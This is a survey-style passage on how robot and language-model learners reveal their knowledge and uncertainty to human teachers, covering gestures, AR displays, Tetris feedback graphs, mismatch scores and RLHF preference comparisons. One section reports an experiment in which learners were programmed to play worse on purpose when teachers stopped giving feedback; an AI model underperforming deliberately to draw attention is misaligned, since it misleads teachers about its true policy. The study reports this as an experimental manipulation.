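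To request an arrangement, Simon pointed at the piece to replace, looked at the group of pieces with the right size and shape, and lit up its ears in the right colour. The sequence meant "Can we put the small red circle here?" If Simon was unsure when the teacher tested it, it also shrugged to convey how uncertain it was. The request was meant to convey what it was uncertain about.

In a pilot study with nine people, seven saw these gestures, but only two of those seven understood the requests. Some of the others thought the gestures meant that a shape was relevant, or thought Simon's ears had turned red because it was angry.

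| | Understood the requests (2 people) | Misread them (5 people) | Saw no such gestures (2 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of what Simon learned | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Total teaching time | 20 min | 32 min | 25 min |

With so few people, none of these differences is statistically significant. The accuracy figure for the last group is also doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives 71% as the average for the last two groups together. But misread gestures might plausibly be worse than none. People who saw no gestures knew they had to keep track of the lesson themselves and worked through the possibilities in order. Those who misread the gestures seem to have assumed Simon was keeping track. About 30% of their examples taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% in the group without gestures.

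Even the two people who understood Simon wanted more control. One answered every request but added extra examples just in case, and the other sometimes "gave in" to the robot out of pity. The two who saw no requests wanted Simon to ask questions, or wanted to ask it what it didn't understand.

### Questions that show what the robot knows

A robot can also ask a question by acting out the possible answers. For example, an arm learning to assemble a chair might show its teacher two paths. Both begin by picking up the same chair leg but then carry it to different places, which suggests that the robot knows which leg to take but not where it goes. The teacher's choice trains the robot, and the question conveys the robot's policy and uncertainty to the teacher.

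Robots usually choose the question they expect to learn the most from, without considering what the teacher will infer from it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Here's What I've Learned* that such questions can mislead the teacher. In their example, a robot has learned to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them.

| The question is meant to | Path 1 | Path 2 | The teacher concludes that the robot | The answer tells the robot |
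|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the robot | Stays low and stacks | Stays high and doesn't stack | Is unsure about height and stacking | The preferred height |
| Inform the teacher | Goes low, then high, and stacks | Goes high, then low, and stacks | Knows how to stack but not how high to go | Nothing, because the average heights are equal |
| Do both | Stays low and stacks | Starts high, then comes down and stacks | Knows how to stack but not how high to go | The preferred height |

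To choose questions that do both, the robot needs a model of what people infer from them. Habibian and colleagues summarize the robot's state as a list z, which contains the average of each feature in the behaviour it has learned and how much that feature varies. A question Q has a similar list, z_Q, calculated from the paths it shows. They assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned, so that

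P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−|z_Q − z|²).

In the dish example, suppose the learned behaviour has an average stacking error of 0 with a standard deviation of 0, and an average height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question with one path at height 0 and stacking error 0, and another at height 1 and stacking error 1, has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on both features. The squared distance between the two lists is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.54, so the question scores e^−0.54, or about 0.58. A question with two paths that both stack correctly, at heights 0.2 and 0.8, matches the learned behaviour exactly and scores 1.

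The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

I + λB,

where I is the information it expects to gain from the answer and B is the probability that the teacher will attach to the robot's true state after seeing the question. A designer who sets λ to 0 gets a robot that cares only about its own learning, while a very large λ produces one that asks only to inform the teacher. For values in between, the balance shifts over time. As the robot learns, there is less information left to gain, so I shrinks towards zero and the questions increasingly serve to show the teacher what it has learned.

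In simulations, the trade-off was mild. Questions chosen to benefit only the robot or only the teacher helped the other no more than random questions did. With λ at 1, the robot learned about as fast as when it chose questions only for its own benefit, and the teacher learned about as much about the robot's state as when it chose them only for the teacher's. But this was an easy test, because the simulated teachers interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed. They also had to remember about three recent questions, since considering only the latest one did not improve their understanding.

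Experiments with people partly support the model. Fifty people watched videos of questions designed to inform the teacher and correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was still unsure about. Ten others taught a real robot arm, once with each method. They found the balanced questions easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen only for the robot's benefit, but noticed no significant difference in what the robot had learned by the end. In a follow-up with ten new people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot's questions served only its own learning, people could not tell what it had learned, even for preferences it had mastered.

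In two studies from 2026, the robot tells the teacher about a specific gap. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the gap is in the demonstrations. Suppose a teacher shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but it passes a laptop at 10, then 40, then 25 cm. The teacher may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it, and the demonstrations don't show which. The software compares the variation in each feature with simulated examples in which the demonstrator either pursued or ignored that feature. If the teacher seems to have ignored the distance to the laptop, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations.

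Unlike Sophie's glances and Simon's shrug, this message conveys both that the robot is uncertain and what it is uncertain about. In a test with a real robot arm, people gave more informative corrections after hearing it than after only watching the robot's behaviour or receiving no guidance. However, the robot can ask only about features on its list, so it won't mention distance to the laptop if that feature isn't included. The researchers narrowed the list by having a language model judge which features mattered.

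Mirenzi and Admoni address the case where a teacher doesn't know what the robot has since learned from a colleague. Their robot shows two table settings and marks the one it now believes is better, for instance with the cup to the right of the plate. The teacher can then move on and show that the cup should also be behind the plate. A simple version of the message summarizes the robot's average belief. For a tailored version, the robot estimates what the teacher thinks it knows and picks the pair that best corrects the teacher's beliefs. In a two-dimensional example where those beliefs are 2 bits out of date, the tailored message removes all 2 bits and the summary removes 0.68.

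In one experiment, 101 people took turns teaching a robot with a simulated colleague whose lessons they could not see. The robot ended up closer to the correct arrangement with tailored messages than with summaries or no messages, but the gains were small. The effect size compared with no messages was 0.30, which means about 62% of people would do better with the messages if the differences followed a normal distribution. People's own lessons did not improve the robot significantly more with tailored messages than with summaries. Participants had to restate each message in their own words before continuing, so people who could ignore the messages might gain less.

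### Vibrations, sounds and augmented reality

Some robots have no face, and their movements may be too slow or too subtle to interpret. Habibian and colleagues review devices that add a separate signal while the teacher watches or handles the robot. Augmented reality (AR) headsets draw virtual objects over the wearer's view of the room, and haptic devices communicate through touch.

| Signal | What the teacher finds out | Part of learner state |
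|---|---|---|
| AR labels on objects | What the robot has recognised | Perception |
| AR markers along a path | Where the robot has learned to go | Policy |
| A wristband that vibrates | That the robot is unsure of its next action | Uncertainty |
| Inflatable pads around the robot's joints | Which joint the robot is unsure how to move | Uncertainty |
| A spoken rule, such as when it inspects a part | Why the robot acts as it does | Policy |

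A sound or vibration can reach a teacher who is looking elsewhere, but it can't convey much detail. A beep may mean that the robot needs help without indicating where. Speech can convey more, but in one experiment in the review, people spotted errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused explanations than after extensive ones. Headsets can show exact positions in the room. In another experiment, people who watched simulated robot movements through a headset misjudged them as often as people who used an ordinary screen, but they preferred the headset.

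Habibian and colleagues also ran their own case study, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by pushing the arm to the right positions. The robot had already learned the task roughly from a few demonstrations. It decided where to go next by averaging the proposals of several neural networks trained on the same corrections, and it treated strong disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Each person taught the robot in three ways.

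- With no added signal, they could judge the robot only by its movements.
- With a screen, they saw a simulated arm and coloured spheres that marked the robot's planned positions, green where it was confident and red where it was not.
- With a headset and wristband, they saw the markers in the room itself, and the band squeezed their wrist when the robot approached a position it was unsure about.

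Without added signals, people misread which chair leg the robot was working on 35% of the time. One person saw the arm reaching for the leftmost leg and "corrected" it towards the rightmost. With the screen or the headset, nobody made this mistake. The robot also placed the parts least accurately after lessons without signals, more accurately after lessons with the screen, and most accurately after lessons with the headset and wristband.

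The case study doesn't show which piece of information helped. The screen and the headset showed both where the robot intended to go and how sure it was. A marker on a chair leg made it obvious which leg the robot had chosen, so teachers might have done just as well without the colours or the squeeze. The headset and wristband were also always used together. People preferred both kinds of added signal to none, but only the screen significantly increased their trust in the robot.

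AR can also prepare a teacher before the lesson. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) addresses demonstrations that complete the task but are hard to learn from. In its simulations, variations in path, timing or contact angle lowered the robot's success by 70 percentage points on average, although every demonstration succeeded. The researchers tested which demonstrations produced good policies and turned the results into AR guidance. In a study with 20 novices, the trained group's demonstrations produced policies with success rates 63 percentage points higher on a block task, even after the guidance was removed. Trained teachers still had an advantage on new tasks two months later. They had learned what generally works for such a robot. That knowledge may reduce the need for live signals, but it can't reveal what a particular robot has just learned incorrectly.

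### Confident and wrong

All of these signals reflect what the learner has computed, which may be wrong. Suppose a player once praised Sophie for picking up the spoon when it should have fetched the bowl, and the estimates for every other action are still zero. Sophie now has only one leading option, so it looks at the spoon for a second and picks it up, just as it would if the spoon were the right choice. A player who helps only when Sophie hesitates will not step in.

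Agreement among neural networks can mislead in the same way. On the café's original shelf, networks that have learned to take mugs and networks that have learned to take red things will all pick the red mug, so the marker will be green. When blue mugs and red glasses arrive, the networks may disagree and turn the marker red before the robot takes the wrong thing. But if every network has learned to take red things, the marker will stay green while the robot makes mistakes.

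A teacher can also read confidence into a movement that gives no information about it. In Huang and colleagues' online experiment, some learners moved towards their guess at a fixed speed, however unsure they were. Their teachers tended to overestimate how well they had learned the shape rule, possibly because steady movement looked like steady confidence. Teaching and final performance did not differ significantly from those with variable-speed learners, so the harm was to teachers' beliefs about the learner. The PR2's head movements could mislead teachers more seriously. When the robot looked at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod, so a wrong guess could look like a sign that it had understood.

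One advantage of a visible guess over a display of confidence is that the teacher can check it immediately. A teacher who knows that the square object in their hand belongs in the square bin can see that a robot looking at the round bin is wrong, however quickly it turned its head. If a green marker means only "confident", the teacher cannot check anything until the robot acts. However, the guess covers only one object, and a robot that looks at the correct bin may have chosen it because it was the nearest.

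## Graphs, scores and messages about the learning

A robot's glance at a bin shows the teacher something about one object at one moment. To judge the training as a whole, the teacher has to remember and combine many such moments. Software can do this instead and display a graph of the learner's progress, a score for the last lesson or a map of the situations the learner can't handle yet. These displays change how people teach, but they don't always improve the teaching.

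### Two graphs above a Tetris board

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) added a bar graph to the Tetris game in which people train TAMER learners. Seventy people signed up online and could train a learner as often as they liked for a week. The researchers excluded 19 who never started or who returned under the wrong ID, which left 51. Sixteen of these saw the plain game, 19 saw a graph of the learner's uncertainty about each placement, and 16 saw a graph of the lines it had cleared in each game. The learning algorithm was the same for everyone and did not use either graph.

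"Uncertainty" here meant how unfamiliar the board was. The software described each board by 46 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It then found the three most similar boards that had already received feedback and combined their distances from the current board, nearest first:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃.

Suppose the distances are 10, 20 and 40, so U is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the teacher presses a key, the current board joins the list at a distance of zero. The three smallest distances become 0, 10 and 20, and U drops to 6. The drop is the same whether the teacher pressed "good" or "bad", and whether or not the teacher was right.

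| | No graph | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training, compared with no graph | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Amount of feedback, compared with no graph | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

Teachers gave significantly more feedback when shown either graph. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, even on one-sided tests against no graph (p = 0.24 for the uncertainty graph and 0.27 for the performance graph). The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the performance graph improved the learners' play. It is safer to conclude that nearly four times as much feedback produced no measurable improvement.

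### Working to lower the bar

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a management saying, "you get what you measure". People tend to try to improve a number they can see. Teachers who saw the lines cleared tried to get more lines, and teachers who saw the uncertainty bar tried to shrink it. The easiest way to shrink it was to press a key after every placement, even when they had no opinion about it. Pressing a key arbitrarily does more harm than not pressing one, because TAMER ignores silence.

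The feedback records fit this account. After about 300 placements, teachers with the uncertainty graph began giving feedback on a wider range of boards than the other groups. Those who kept to a narrower range trained better learners. Among teachers with the uncertainty graph, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse learners (a correlation of −0.73), perhaps because they were more eager to relieve the learner's uncertainty. However, this was one of 24 correlations that the researchers tested, and only 38 people filled in the questionnaire.

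Li and colleagues then simulated a distracted teacher. They took the training records of the group with no graph and added random praise or criticism, with probability ε, at moments when the teacher had stayed silent. They retrained TAMER on the altered records ten times for each teacher. As ε rose, the learner's uncertainty and final performance both fell. When ε was 25%, both were close to the averages for the real teachers who saw the uncertainty graph.

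After the first 400 placements, the real learners' uncertainty was lower than the simulation predicted, and an ε of 50% fitted better. The researchers suggest that teachers became more distracted once the learner stopped improving. The simulation shows that random key presses could cause a drop of this size, but this doesn't show that people pressed keys at random, because the researchers chose the ε that fitted best and the drop itself may be due to chance.

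### A learner that plays worse when ignored

A learner can also attract the teacher's attention through its behaviour. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested this with TAMER and Tetris. To check first whether it matters that teachers know they are teaching, they told 27 students that the program was learning from them and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their learners played.

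In the second experiment, with 79 students, some learners were programmed to play worse when feedback slowed. The software tracked how often the teacher had responded to recent placements, giving each placement a fifth of the weight of the one after it. If a teacher who had always responded missed one placement, the measured frequency fell from 100% to 20%, and missing the next cut it to 4%. The lower the frequency, the more likely the learner was to choose a placement it rated poorly, and sometimes it chose the worst one available.

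In one comparison group, the learner always made the placement it rated best. In the other, it made bad placements on a schedule taken from another teacher's session, so their timing did not depend on when its own teacher was silent.

Across all the teachers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers then removed every teacher whose learner could not regularly clear more than ten lines, along with anyone matched to such a teacher, because a deliberate mistake is hard to notice in a learner that always plays badly. Among the 36 teachers who remained, learners that made deliberate mistakes when ignored got more feedback than learners that always did their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

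The extra feedback didn't help. Across all teachers, learners that had always made their best moves during training played significantly better than either of the other groups in the final test, where every learner made its best moves. Knox and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback on bad moves may teach a learner to distinguish mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to distinguish good moves from the best. Or the lapses may have frustrated the teachers, who then gave worse feedback. Lapses also mislead teachers about the learner's policy, which matters if they judge each move against what they think the learner usually does.

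### Comparing the lesson with the teacher's intention

A robot may learn something from a lesson without learning what the teacher had in mind. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, built a score to detect this. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot to solve a sudoku-like puzzle by filling a 3×3 grid with tokens so that no colour, shape or size repeats in any row or column.

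The teacher had 25 turns and showed the robot three tokens on each. The robot followed a fixed rule instead of learning by reinforcement. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", for example, and three tokens of different shapes taught it the concept "unique shapes". On each turn, the teacher also typed up to ten words about what they meant to teach. The robot never saw these words. A language model matched them to a list of concepts, and the software compared the result with what the robot had learned:

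S = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned).

The score S was 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. If the robot learned nothing, the software set S to 1. The feedback was based on the average score so far.

Suppose a teacher writes "different shapes and colors" and shows a large blue circle, a medium red circle and a medium yellow square. The tokens have three colours but only two shapes, so the robot learns "unique colours" and nothing about shapes. The formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, although the robot missed one of the two intended concepts. The paper scores this example 0.5, which is what the formula would give if it divided by the number of intended concepts, so it is unclear which score the participants' feedback was based on.

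The two versions agree when the lesson goes completely wrong. If the teacher writes that the robot should recognise large tokens but shows it three small ones, the robot learns "small" and S is 1. A message that reported only whether the robot had learned something would have been positive and might have encouraged the teacher to repeat the mistake.

Fifty participants received feedback based on the mismatch score, 50 received the simpler message and 50 received neither. Everyone saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth turn.

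| | Mismatch score | Simple message | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts taught, as a share of the maximum | 80.9% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns" (1–5) | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| "I know how the supervisor's score is calculated…" (1–5) | 1.78 | 2.24 | – |
| "I was frustrated…" (1–5) | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

The mismatch score was clearly better than no message (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the simple message was barely significant on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The simple message was not significantly better than no message.

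Teachers who received the mismatch score did not report understanding the robot better. Richter and colleagues argue that these teachers did understand it better, because their robots learned concepts faster. But the teachers could have improved without knowing why. Richter and colleagues also suggest that the score helped because it did not reward lessons that succeeded by accident, which made teachers less likely to pursue a wrong strategy.

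### Showing demonstrators what they have missed

A person giving demonstrations has to choose which situation to demonstrate next. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured how well people make this choice. They defined teaching efficiency as the share of situations the robot can handle divided by the number of demonstrations. If a robot succeeds from 90% of starting points after six demonstrations, its teacher's efficiency is 15%.

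In the first experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area, which the software divided into 140 points. The teachers' median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback and 13.4% when they saw a map after each demonstration. The map showed the robot's predicted paths in green where it would succeed and red where it would fail. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference. Everyone taught under all three conditions, and the paper doesn't mention varying the order, so practice may explain part of the gain.

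A complete map is harder to provide when the robot has to carry out each test physically. In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. Each worker taught three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The first group saw no attempts by the robot until the session ended. The second saw it repeat each demonstration, and the third chose which plants to test it on. After every demonstration, the fourth saw it attempt the same five plants, one in each corner of the tray and one in the centre.

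| What teachers saw during the session | Average efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| A repeat of each demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tests they chose themselves | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

The fixed tests nearly eliminated redundant demonstrations. People who chose their own tests benefited much less, which suggests that novices don't know which tests will reveal what a robot has learned. Repeats instead helped people avoid demonstrating on the wrong plant. Nobody who saw repeats made this mistake, which occurred three or four times in each of the other groups.

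But the last column shows that robots learned less of the tray when teachers saw the five tests. Each group taught 27 sessions, or 2,700 plant positions in total. With the tests, about 31% of those positions were still not covered at the end, compared with 18% when teachers saw nothing. The teachers who saw the tests were more efficient only because they gave fewer demonstrations. One attempt took about 25 seconds, so the five tests added about two minutes to every demonstration. Sena and Howard could not tell whether teachers ran out of time or stopped too soon.

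Recent systems avoid this delay by letting people demonstrate without a robot. The teacher performs the task with a handheld gripper that records its movements, and a robot later learns to imitate them. *EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adds a headset that displays three scores from 0 to 100 before each recording. The scores measure how much the gripper's view, the headset's view and the hand's position differ from those in earlier recordings. If the scores are low, the teacher can move the objects or start from another angle.

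| Robot's success rate | 200 demonstrations, no scores | 200, with scores | 400, no scores | 400, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | 40% | 65% | 70% | 100% |
| Sort two peppers | 10% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Put garlic in a drawer | 0% | 15% | 0% | 50% |

On the pepper task, 200 guided demonstrations worked as well as 400 unguided ones. Checking the scores and rearranging the scene added an average of 4.3 seconds to each guided demonstration. But the guided teachers could also start recording in the middle of a task, and the software filtered out faulty recordings, so the scores may not explain all of the improvement. Each success rate also comes from only 20 trials.

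Like the uncertainty bar in Tetris, these scores measure the distance from earlier examples, but people can improve them in a different way. A Tetris teacher can't choose the next board and can lower the bar only by pressing a key, whether or not they have an opinion. A person with a gripper can set up a new situation and perform the task correctly in it, so trying to improve the score produces a useful example.

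### Showing where the current policy would fail

A situation can be new without being difficult for the learner, so *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the teacher what the current policy would do. The teacher holds a gripper with a phone attached, and the screen displays the planned path as a row of virtual coins over the real scene. The teacher follows the coins until the path looks wrong, then demonstrates the right movement. The software retrains the policy within minutes, so the next path reflects the correction.

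On four tasks, this approach needed as little as half the data that ordinary demonstrations needed to reach the same performance. On a block-sorting task, a policy trained with 50 corrections made with the phone scored 0.91, compared with 0.88 for 50 corrections made while a real robot carried out the policy. Each correction took 56 seconds with the phone and 92 with the robot. With only 20 trials per policy, the scores are effectively equal, but the phone saved time and avoided having a half-trained robot handle the objects.

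In the towel-folding task, an expert without such a display watched videos of the robot's failures and recorded corrections, and the robot's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Corrections made with the live display raised it to 0.88. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who can see the policy's plan avoid recording misleading recoveries.

The display also has to be updated as the learner changes. In another version, teachers saw the original policy's plans throughout, even after making corrections. Results on a seasoning-pouring task varied much more with this outdated display than with the live one (a variance of 0.30 compared with 0.08). *SteerUMI* (2026) instead records past problems by marking the places in the room where the teacher and the policy disagreed, so that teachers can return and add examples there.

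### Varying the situation but not the method

Novelty can also harm learning. Simulations in *Training Humans to Teach Robots* showed that robots learn poorly from successful demonstrations that vary in path, grip or timing. On a grasping task, varying only the path cut the robots' success rate from 87.5% to 10%. A display that rewarded every kind of variety would encourage teachers to give such demonstrations.

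The two findings are compatible, because a teacher can vary the situation without varying the method. Even the simulated demonstrations that used only one method began from random positions. Xu and colleagues show their scores while the teacher is arranging the scene, before recording starts, and don't ask for a new way of grasping a pepper. Different methods can also be useful if the teacher shows each one consistently. When the trained novices later demonstrated two routes around an obstacle, their robots used both and succeeded in 48.5% of trials, compared with 24.5% for robots taught by untrained people.

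*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) used an interface to encourage people to give demonstrations that fitted with another person's. Policies trained with the help of these demonstrations did better than those trained with unprompted ones, by 6.1% on a task with a round nut and 11% on one with a hammer. The hammer result came from only four people, and the prompts helped three of them.

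### A number worth improving and a way to improve it

Two properties help explain which displays worked: whether improving the displayed quantity also improves the learner, and whether the display helps the teacher decide what to do next.

| Display | Could look better without the learner improving | Suggests a next step |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty graph in Tetris | Yes, after any key press | Yes, give feedback on this board |
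| Performance graph in Tetris | Only by luck | No |
| Message that the robot learned something | Yes, if it learned the wrong concept | No |
| Map of successes and failures in the maze | No | Yes, demonstrate near the red paths |
| The policy's planned path | Rarely | Yes, correct it where it goes wrong |

The performance graph kept teachers' attention on the goal, but a short bar didn't show them which placements to correct. That may be why people trained for more than twice as long without a clear improvement in play. The uncertainty graph did direct teachers to particular boards, but it rewarded any response, whether or not the response improved play.

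Clear instructions aren't enough if they don't lead to demonstrations the robot can learn from. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, ten novices received live warnings about their view, speed, possible collisions and movements the robot could not follow. A warning about speed is easy to act on, yet the robots they taught succeeded in only 20% of trials with a prism and 27% with a cube, compared with 15% and 25% for robots taught without warnings. Success rates were 75% and 91% when people had practised with cues based on what the robot learned from best, then gave their final demonstrations without guidance. The two kinds of guidance differed in both content and timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But the warnings mainly helped people make movements the robot could carry out, not necessarily ones it could learn from.

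Written messages can also suggest a next step. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes earlier systems that followed each demonstration with a score or a replay, and proposes immediate, plain-language feedback that diagnoses the problem. If the diagnosis is right, a teacher who reads that the gripper closed too early learns more than one who sees a score of 6 out of 10.

No study has varied both properties in one experiment, and the studies compared here used different tasks, learners and measures of success. The maze and handheld-gripper studies also used imitation learning, in which each example includes the right action. People who teach a reinforcement learner only through praise and criticism may need a different display.

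A path can show exactly where the policy will fail, but Fang and colleagues point out that it can't reliably reveal problems with force or friction. If a robot were about to press a soap pump too gently, the coins marking its path on the phone could still lead to the right place, and the teacher would see nothing to correct.

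## Comparing outputs when annotators cannot see what the model knows

People who train language models with RLHF rarely see a graph, a glance or a planned path. They usually see a prompt and two answers, and click the better one. This judgement, called a preference comparison, is quick and takes little training, but the annotator learns nothing about the model beyond the text of the two answers.

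### From choices to scores

RLHF uses these choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which appears in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) and most other work on the subject. For answers A and B, it is

P(the annotator picks A) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

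The number β describes how consistent the annotator is. When β is zero, the annotator picks either answer with equal probability. As β grows, the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer more reliably.

If the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and β is 1, it predicts that annotators will pick A 73% of the time. If the software stored a separate score for each answer and used a step size of 0.5, one new choice would have these effects.

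| | Before | After a choice of A | After a choice of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Score of B | 0 | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| Predicted chance that people pick A | 73% | 78% | 57% |

The unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one would. A real reward model computes all its scores with one network, so the update also changes the scores of similar answers that nobody has compared.

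Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every score makes no difference. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that unlimited comparisons would determine the total reward of every sequence of events, up to a constant added to all of them. This is enough to identify the best policy. The proof assumes that the annotator sees everything that happened and chooses as the formula describes.

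A single choice leaves out most of what the annotator noticed. Someone who prefers one of two answers about descaling a kettle may have liked its accuracy, its brevity or a warning in the last line. The reward model has to infer the reason for the choice and which sentence mattered from many other comparisons, much as it would with a three-star rating for a long clip.

The click also doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was. The software infers the strength of a preference from how many annotators share it. If a share p of annotators pick A over B and β is 1, the fitted reward gap between them is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a correctly spelled answer to one with a glaring mistake, but only 60% prefer the right dose of a medicine to a wrong one, because few of them can tell which is right. The fitted gap is 2.94 for the spelling and 0.41 for the dose. The reward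 model therefore penalises the spelling mistake about seven times as heavily as the wrong dose, although anyone who recognised the wrong dose would have disagreed with that weighting.

### Comparing more, or comparing better

Asking annotators to rank several answers can yield more comparisons from each of them. Annotators for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt (Shi, 2026, *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*). A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

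*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets teachers compare whole groups of clips of a simulated robot. The software sorts the clips by similarity and arranges them around a circular chart. The teacher picks two groups, perhaps five clips of falling over and five of hopping forward, and marks the better one. The software then turns that one judgement into many pairwise comparisons. The chart also shows the teacher the range of things the learner currently does, which a teacher who sees one pair at a time has to piece together from memory.

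Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used both interfaces to teach a one-legged robot to hop to the right. Each had 21 minutes to give feedback through each interface, and the researchers varied which interface came first.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the final policies | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better policy | 3 | 7 |

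Teachers gave 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs. The difference in reward was not statistically significant, and Kompatscher and colleagues say their sample was too small to claim one. Most teachers found the group interface more useful but harder to use. The person who trained the best policy overall, using groups, also trained the second-best policy with pairs and described pairs as less mentally demanding.

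The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a 69.34% increase in returns, from simulated teachers. This seems to be a difference on a rescaled axis where the middle half of all results spans 100%, so it doesn't mean the robots earned 69% more reward. The simulated teacher that explored the chart also chose groups by their true average rewards, which a person can only estimate by eye. When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, exploring the chart was no longer significantly better than judging pairs (p = 0.078). Groups the software chose did significantly worse than pairs. Much of the benefit of groups therefore seems to come from the extra preferences, though choosing good groups matters too.

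Text is slower to compare than video, because the annotator has to read both answers and remember them. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims. A sentence about an actor might become four claims: he acts, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing his first feature. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The annotator can still read the original answers.

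In an online experiment, 160 people made five comparisons with DxHF and five with plain text. They chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out answers from people who were completely certain. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Shi and colleagues add that claims are a poor basis for judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text.

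The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset, so they measured whether DxHF helped people agree with earlier annotators. They also removed questions that required professional knowledge. DxHF may help someone who has lost track of two long answers, but the study doesn't show whether it helps someone who doesn't know which answer is true.

Shi, who worked on both of these interfaces, compares them with four others and divides the work of such an interface into choosing outputs, transforming them into something easier to judge, displaying them, letting people explore them, and collecting feedback. The six differ a great deal in the early stages, but all of them reduce the feedback to choices between pairs. In Shi's comparison, none of them shows the annotator what the model knows. Shi calls for displays of a model's intermediate reasoning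 and for richer feedback, such as corrections and descriptions. FeedbackGPT collected comments of this kind from chatbot users, but a reward model fitted only to pairs cannot use them.

### When a correct answer teaches the wrong thing

Annotators also write answers for a model to imitate, usually before any comparisons begin. Suppose an annotator looks up the question "Where is Benedict located?" and correctly answers "Hubbard County". If the model already associates Benedict with Hubbard County, training on this answer teaches it to state a fact it has already learned. Otherwise, the training teaches it to name a specific place without any basis for choosing it. Thousands of such examples may teach the model to invent answers, which researchers call hallucination.

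| The annotator writes | The model knows the fact | The model doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Hubbard County" | Learns to state what it knows | May learn to state what it doesn't know |
| "I don't know" | May learn to withhold what it knows | Learns to admit ignorance |

In the hidden-knowledge problem, the annotator can't see what the model knows. Even an annotator who knows everything about Benedict may not know which row to choose, just as the café owner with two robots couldn't tell which lesson each one needed.

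Leo Gao's essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* is an early statement of the argument, about a model trained to copy a person who knows more than it does. Suppose 60% of a delivery company's parcels arrive on Tuesday and 40% on Wednesday, and the people who write example replies can see each customer's order on another screen. Their replies always give the right day. A model that can't see the orders learns to write "Tuesday" in 60% of its replies and "Wednesday" in 40%, as confidently as they did. It is right only 52% of the time, and it never offers to check because the people it copies never needed to.

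In Gao's notation, P(x) = Σₕ P(x|h)P(h), where x is the reply and h is the hidden information. A model that copies the replies in effect picks h at random, in proportion to how common it is, and then replies as though it had been shown h. The reverse happens when the model knows more than the person. If the person often needs a calculator, the model will keep using one for sums it could do unaided. Gao considers the first problem, overconfidence, the greater danger because it "fails silently". If the designers forget to supply some information, nothing in the reply shows that it is missing.

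### Experiments with unknown facts

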